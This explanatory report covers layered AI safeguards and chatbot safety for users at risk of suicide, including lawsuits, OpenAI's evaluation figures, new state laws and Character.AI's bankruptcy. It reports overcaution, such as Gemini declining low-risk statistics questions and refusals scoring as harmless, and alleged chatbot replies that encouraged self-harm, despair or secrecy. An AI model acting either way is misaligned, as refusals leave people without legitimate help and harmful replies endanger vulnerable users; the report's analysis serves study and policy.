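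The same test should measure both harm and usefulness. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that refusals contributed to Claude models' low harmfulness scores, because the raters' scale placed refusals in its least harmful category. On that scale, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A fairer test would pair each harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one and report how many of each the system answered. It would also break down the results by language and dialect, and repeat the privacy and bias tests.

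Small tests and small samples of live replies cannot show that a risk is very low. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of answers are harmful, testers need about 3,000 requests with no harmful answers, and the result applies only to requests like those in the test.

### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one requires explaining why the combined mitigations should work, not just listing them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to document their safeguards in a similar way and to estimate the residual risk, or what remains with those safeguards in place.

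A clinic could write a short safety case for its chatbot. The main claim might be that the chatbot is safe enough to answer adults' questions about 40 common medicines. The case would then break that claim into parts that someone could test.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely gives a wrong dose | No wrong doses in 3,000 realistic test questions | A new model, or medicines outside the test |
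| The pharmacist catches most wrong doses | The share of planted mistakes that the pharmacist finds | More answers than the pharmacist has time to read |
| The two safeguards fail in different cases | The pharmacist's results on mistakes that the chatbot actually made | The pharmacist starts using the same model to check answers |
| Patients still get useful help | The share of harmless questions that receive a full answer | A new filter that blocks ordinary questions |

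A test that uses only planted mistakes could overestimate the pharmacist's contribution, because planted mistakes may be easier to notice than the chatbot's own, which tend to look plausible.

A company that wants to launch a product has a motive to write a favourable case. To counter this, it can ask somebody outside the project to write the strongest argument against release, using the same evidence. The case should also name the person who must reconsider it when one of the conditions in the last column occurs.

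### When an extra layer makes people careless

People may take less care when they believe another safeguard will catch their mistakes. Johnson and colleagues' warning about bowtie diagrams crowded with barriers points to the same danger. The size of this effect for AI safeguards is uncertain, but a simple example shows when it would matter most.

Suppose a law firm's drafts contain 100 invented citations and 100 real ones that the AI tool has misdescribed. A careful reader misses 10% of each kind, so 20 errors reach the court. The firm then adds a database search that catches 90% of the invented citations but none of the misdescribed ones. The reader relaxes and now misses half of the 110 remaining errors, so 55 reach the court.

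| | Invented citations filed | Misdescribed citations filed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Database search and relaxed reader | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The new layer still reduces the problem the firm bought it for, but the damage comes from the errors it cannot detect. The firm should tell readers exactly what the search covers, and keep planting both kinds of error in practice drafts to see whether they become less attentive. A company can make the same mistake if it assumes that a developer's filter covers a harm that the developer left to its customers.

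### When one strong measure is better

Sometimes a team should improve or replace a safeguard instead of adding another. Dung and Mai compare ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If the ten techniques fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

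One measure may also make another unnecessary. Duddu and colleagues note that a privacy method that prevents a model from revealing a sensitive characteristic, such as race or sex, can also make its decisions fairer across groups. Adding a separate fairness method might then take extra work and risk a conflict between the two methods for little benefit.

Removing the dangerous function is often the strongest single measure. For example, a clinic can limit its chatbot to finding approved leaflets. The clinic then doesn't need three filters to catch invented doses, though it still has to check that the chatbot displays the right leaflet. This is a reasonable trade if a pharmacist can answer unusual questions.

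This approach is less suitable when a single failure could kill many people. Dung and Mai argue that no known technique is reliable enough on its own for catastrophic risks, and even a measure that looks nearly perfect may have an undiscovered flaw. A developer facing such risks needs several layers, and should spend any additional money on the one least likely to fail in the same cases as the others. That may mean paying for a safeguard it doesn't control, such as better screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

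## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide

People sometimes tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. A good reply takes them seriously, withholds anything that could help them hurt themselves, and makes it easier for them to reach human support, such as 988, the 24-hour US crisis line for calls and texts. Replies can also do harm, for example by agreeing that the person's situation is hopeless or encouraging them to hide their suicidal thoughts from their family. Since 2025, developers, designers, operations staff and lawmakers have taken steps to prevent harmful replies, partly because of lawsuits by bereaved families.

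### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and supplying a defective product. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

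OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes OpenAI's court filing, which states that Raine had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That number suggests that ChatGPT often detected the danger, but it does not show that its other replies were safe. It also raises the question of what a product should do when the same advice has failed dozens of times.

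Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to fictional characters, has faced similar claims. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 following a romantic relationship with one of the characters. The company settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide in early 2026, so no court decided what happened in those cases.

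In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of the cases against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though other reports count 12. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In October eight states filed their own suits under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into the product.

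The court decisions described in these reports concern procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge allowed a case about a man who killed his mother and himself to go ahead alongside the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. Legislators who named a law after Adam Raine went further than the courts have, stating as fact in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

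### Why the cause is uncertain

People already at risk of suicide may turn to a chatbot because they can use it at night and without fear of judgment. Some of them would die by suicide even if they never used one. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries, but a list of users who died by suicide can't establish the chatbot's overall effect.

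The arithmetic also does not show that chatbots are harmless. A chatbot could make things worse for some users and help others, and the people it helped would not appear in any lawsuit. Courts also ask a narrower question than researchers do. In California, it is usually whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm, so a person's earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically clear the company of liability. The transcript of one user's conversations may be strong evidence about that user but very weak evidence about everyone else.

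A company can act before it is known whether chatbots contribute to suicides. A reply that encourages suicide is a failure whatever its effect, and fixing it takes little effort compared with the harm of a death. Uncertainty about cause matters more for measures with serious drawbacks, such as banning all teenagers or reporting users to the police.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

The most detailed public figures on this problem come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes OpenAI made to the model and the product after working with more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI wrote guides, called taxonomies, that define the features of a sensitive conversation and the replies it wants. Any reply that does not fully meet the guide counts as non-compliant, so the term covers much more than dangerous answers.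 A kind reply that omits a helpline, for example, could presumably fail too.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

| Measurement | Conversations | Compared with | Result on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | Real use | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 | About 65% fewer non-compliant answers |
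| Review by clinicians | 630 answers in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Automated test | More than 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous version of GPT-5 | Compliant answers rose from 77% to 91% |

The 65% and 52% figures differ because they were measured in very different ways, so they do not show that the model did better in real life than in the test. They use different comparison models. OpenAI picked the clinicians' conversations because they were likely to make a model fail, while production traffic includes easier ones. The clinicians used their own judgement as well as OpenAI's guides. The production figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at the time, such as sending sensitive conversations to a safer model, whereas the clinicians judged the model's answers.

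In the automated test, non-compliant answers fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. OpenAI published no starting rate for production traffic, so a 65% reduction there could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, with ten times as many people affected in the first case.

The production estimate also leaves out risky conversations that OpenAI's software did not detect. If the worst replies occur when a user only hints at suicide, the true improvement could be smaller than estimated.

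Clinicians also disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics. If they had judged at random, calling half of all answers undesirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time. The observed agreement is reasonable for a difficult subject, but it means that some answers have no clearly correct label. The reviewers also came from the same network that helped OpenAI write its ideal answers, so they were not fully independent of the standard they applied.

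### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A request that is harmless on its own can be worrying in context. If a user asks for help with a letter telling their sister how much she means to them, a chatbot should normally just help. But if the user wrote an hour earlier that they did not expect to be alive next month, the same request may be a sign of danger. A filter that reads one message at a time would miss that sign.

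OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) also covers long conversations, along with danger signs spread over separate ones. For these signs, a model writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about what the user said earlier. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when a serious safety concern arises.

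In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI again gave no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative change, the rate of safe responses could have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In the second case, the model would still fail 70% of the time, which would be unacceptable.

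The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a nurse asks about a patient's suicide risk, for example, and an inaccurate summary attributes the patient's suicidal thoughts to the nurse, ChatGPT may be too cautious in answering the nurse's later questions about medicines. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but a few such errors would hardly change an average across those chats. Letting users see and correct the summaries would help, though someone in crisis might delete a useful one.

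### Independent evaluations

Outsiders can test a chatbot's replies without access to the company's data. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinical experts to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question 100 times to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the three answered the most dangerous questions directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least dangerous ones. At intermediate risk levels, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish riskier questions from less risky ones. Gemini often declined to answer even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics.

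This test usefully checks for both kinds of error, including withholding statistics that a student writing about suicide prevention needs. But the models tested are now old, and each question was asked on its own. The study of 41 models' answers to mental health questions, described under product design, is likewise better evidence of how often a model recommends a professional than of how it behaves after three hours with a distressed user.

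An independent test of long conversations would be more informative. Clinicians could write 200 conversations in which risk gradually becomes clear and 200 similar ones in which no risk emerges, such as one with a novelist working on a sad chapter. Testers would count each product's dangerous replies and needless interruptions. They should use the finished product, because testing only the model may leave out safety summaries and helpline links. The test cases would have to stay private so developers could not train on them.

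### Reminders, parental controls and age checks

Product designers can change how long people talk to a chatbot and who else knows about it. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions. This reminder is easy to add, but nobody has shown that it protects people at risk. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI found worse outcomes among heavier users but did not establish that heavy use caused them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A reminder after several hours would never reach most of them. It could still reach the few who use ChatGPT heavily, whose usage the average does not show.

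In September 2025 OpenAI began letting parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child cannot use ChatGPT, and switch off features such as memory. If software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. In August 2026 the company added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

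These controls depend on a parent who knows about them and a teenager who accepts the link, so they may do least for teenagers whose parents are absent. An alert can also do harm, for instance if a gay teenager is distressed by a parent's hostility and the alert leads that parent to read the conversation. A teenager who expects an alert may stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot or switch to another. A good design would tell the teenager in advance when an alert could be sent and offer another trusted adult as the contact.

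Age checks determine who gets these protections. Software can estimate age from a person's behaviour, an app store can pass on an age range, or the user can show an identity document. Every method makes mistakes. Some children pass as adults and lose the protections, and some adults have to prove their age to discuss a private problem. Identity documents are more accurate than estimates, but a leak linking people's identities to their conversations about suicide would itself be a serious harm.

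Character.AI went furthest by stopping users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025, as Giella recounts in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It phased in the ban by reducing the daily time limit over several weeks. A ban prevents every bad reply to the children it covers, which no filter can do. It also takes away something a lonely teenager may have relied on every day, so the gradual reduction was sensible. The company can't tell from its own records whether those teenagers then talked more to people or moved to another chatbot, which is the most important question about the ban.

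### Why most alerts would be false

Operations staff have to decide what happens after software flags a user. Because the condition is rare, even a good detector will mostly flag people who are not at risk. Take OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% and imagine a detector that recognises 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector's accuracy is invented. Among a million weekly users:

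| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are correct is:

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

A more sensitive detector would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. If it recognised 99% of the users at risk, about 13% of its alerts would be correct. At the original sensitivity, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 57%. But a stricter detector usually misses more people at risk, and the one in the example already misses 150 in every million users.

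The same problem affects estimates of how common the risk is. This detector flags 1.1% of users, so a company that counted flagged users would get more than seven times the true number at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change its figures a lot.

An alert that is right 12% of the time is good enough for some responses and not for others. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it is a small nuisance. Telling 9,985 families that a relative may be suicidal would cause a lot of fear, and sending the police to their homes could be dangerous. The response should therefore become more intrusive only as the evidence gets stronger:

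- On a weak signal, the chatbot can reply more carefully and ask directly how the person is.
- On a clear statement of suicidal thoughts, it can also offer a crisis line and a button that connects to it.
- On signs of immediate danger, a trained person can read the conversation and decide whether to contact someone.

Having a person read every alert would be impractical. At ten minutes each, the 11,335 alerts would take about 1,890 hours a week, which is full-time work for 47 people. A service with 500 million weekly users would need more than 23,000 reviewers. Human review has to be reserved for the most urgent cases, and even then it may come too late if the queue is long. A company should publish how quickly its reviewers reach urgent cases, since a team that takes two days to do so offers little protection.

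Clinicians are more useful for setting the rules than for reading individual chats. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when to create a safety summary and how long the model should consider it. A smaller company that can't assemble a panel of 170 clinicians could pay a local crisis service to review its rules and a sample of its replies every few months. The service would also know whether the people the chatbot refers get through.

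### Laws on companion chatbots

In October 2025 California passed SB 243, which Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes as the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots. The law defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

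The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires chatbot operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators may not offer a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and they must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

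From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the software finds more of them, or if it flags more people by mistake. The law does not require operators to report how many cases they missed or what happened to users afterwards.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. New York followed in October.

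| Law | Start | Main additions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119, California | Mostly July 2027 | Risk assessment before release, independent audits, age checks, limits on children's use | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, or their parents |
| New York's chatbot law | January 2027 | Ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s, age checks | State attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |

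By default, the Californian law *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and switches off notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. An operator that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law requires the operator to do at least one of two things: notify a linked parent, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This flexibility protects some children from their own families, but it also lets a company avoid difficult calls to parents by adding a crisis-line button. The news article *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) makes the law sound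 stricter than it is, because it describes parental alerts as mandatory when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

SB 1119's rule on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe, which avoids a conflict with OpenAI's safety summaries, since these rely on earlier conversations. New York's law may be stricter. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Governor Kathy Hochul as saying that chatbots may no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. California will require companies to keep some records of a child's risk of self-harm for at least three years. A company that operates in both states will need legal advice on how to reconcile these requirements.

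SB 1119 could also leave children in California with fewer legal protections for six months, unless another rule applies in the meantime. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the reminders every three hours. Californian laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, but most of the replacement rules begin on 1 July 2027.

New York's approach is simpler because it bans types of behaviour instead of requiring assessments and audits. The banned behaviours include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). A company might respond by making its chatbot cold towards every child, including one who has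 just said something frightening, and clinicians would probably not consider that safer.

Regulators can also investigate without accusing a company of breaking the law. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order could make public information that often stays confidential in lawsuits, such as internal test results, but only if the Commission publishes it.

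### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its most valuable assets include models and its users' private conversations. Harrison Dupré reports that the state attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale.

The company held an auction in early December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer will keep the service running and take over users' accounts and chat histories, except for the accounts and associated data of under-18s. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December.

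Excluding minors is an important protection, but it depends on identifying them, and the announcement does not explain how the company does this. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 when signing up may have their conversations sold along with those of adults. The announcement also does not explain what happens to the data excluded from the sale. Deleting it would protect children's privacy but could destroy evidence that a family might need in court.

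Adults have less protection. Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that an earlier version of the deal would have moved adults' chats without new consent, and that the privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed. The company's draft contract also omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for users' data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The buyer has since said it will maintain the existing safety and privacy standards. Users would be better protected if the court made that commitment a condition of the sale, because a later owner could then be held to it.

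Excluding accounts may not remove everything that children contributed, since the sale includes the AI models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had the right to use the data. But if the company ran out of money during the delay, the service could close without warning to the people who depend on it.

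Safeguards that rely on people can also be lost in a sale like this one, because the buyer gets the software but does not automatically get the moderators, the clinicians' advice or the staff who know why a rule exists. State laws will require the new owner to have a crisis protocol from its first day. The right to sue is less reliable, because bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and may leave little money for damages. Regulators could require large companion services to plan for closing or changing owners, including who answers safety alerts during the transition and how much notice users receive.

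### The filled map

The table below applies the mapping procedure to the risk that a user in crisis comes to harm after a chatbot encourages suicide, gives them dangerous information or discourages them from seeking help.

| Actor | Action | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model on clinicians' guidance | OpenAI: 65% fewer non-compliant answers in production, 52% fewer undesired answers in clinicians' review | Over-refusal of questions from students, nurses or bereaved people |
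| Developer | Carry safety information between conversations | OpenAI: 39% improvement in internal tests | Sensitive notes about users, some of them wrong |
| Product designers | Break reminders and time limits | Plausible, but no measured effect on suicide risk | May interrupt someone who has nobody else to talk to |
| Designers and parents | Linked accounts and alerts | Depends on how many families use them | Loss of privacy; danger from a hostile parent |
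| Operator of the service | Age checks, with no open-ended chat for minors | Removes exposure for those it identifies | Collection of identity data; loss of support; moves to other chatbots |
| Operator and clinicians | Human review of urgent alerts | Needs figures on speed, missed cases and outcomes | Strangers read private chats; distress for reviewers |
| Legislators | Published protocols, audits and the right to sue | Mostly too new to judge | Overcautious replies; conflicting rules between states |
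| Bankruptcy court | Conditions on the sale of data | Enforceable, if the court writes them into its order | May lower the price or delay the sale |
| Crisis services | Answer the people whom chatbots refer | Needs data on how many referred users get through | More calls from people who are not in crisis |

These measures leave several gaps. Most of the newer rules protect children, although adults are also at risk and many of the lawsuits concern them. SB 243's crisis protocol covers adults, but the limits on memory, flattery and time do not. None of the measures would do much to protect someone who runs an open-weight companion model on a home computer, where no operator monitors the conversations. Chatbots also refer people to crisis services that the companies do not fund. The fee on large developers suggested earlier for public defences could also help pay for crisis staff.

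*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists research priorities for mental health that overlap with about half of this map. It calls for monitoring to identify vulnerable users and for clear ways to escalate concerns and report incidents, both of which companies have started to do. It also calls for methods to measure and prevent sycophancy, which would help with replies that reinforce a user's despair, and for fast, broad checks for unknown risks before release. The list does not mention parental controls or the sale of users' data, which are questions of policy more than of science.

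The largest difference is its call for real-world trials of mental health effects, with a gradual release like that of a new medicine. OpenAI's figures describe the chatbot's answers and don't show whether users are safer. A developer could release its next safeguard to a randomly chosen half of consenting adult users a month before the rest. Deaths would be too rare to compare, but researchers could ask both groups whether they had contacted a crisis line, a doctor or a friend, and whether their suicidal thoughts had strengthened or weakened. An independent ethics board would need the power to stop the trial early, and every participant would need access to human help from the first day.
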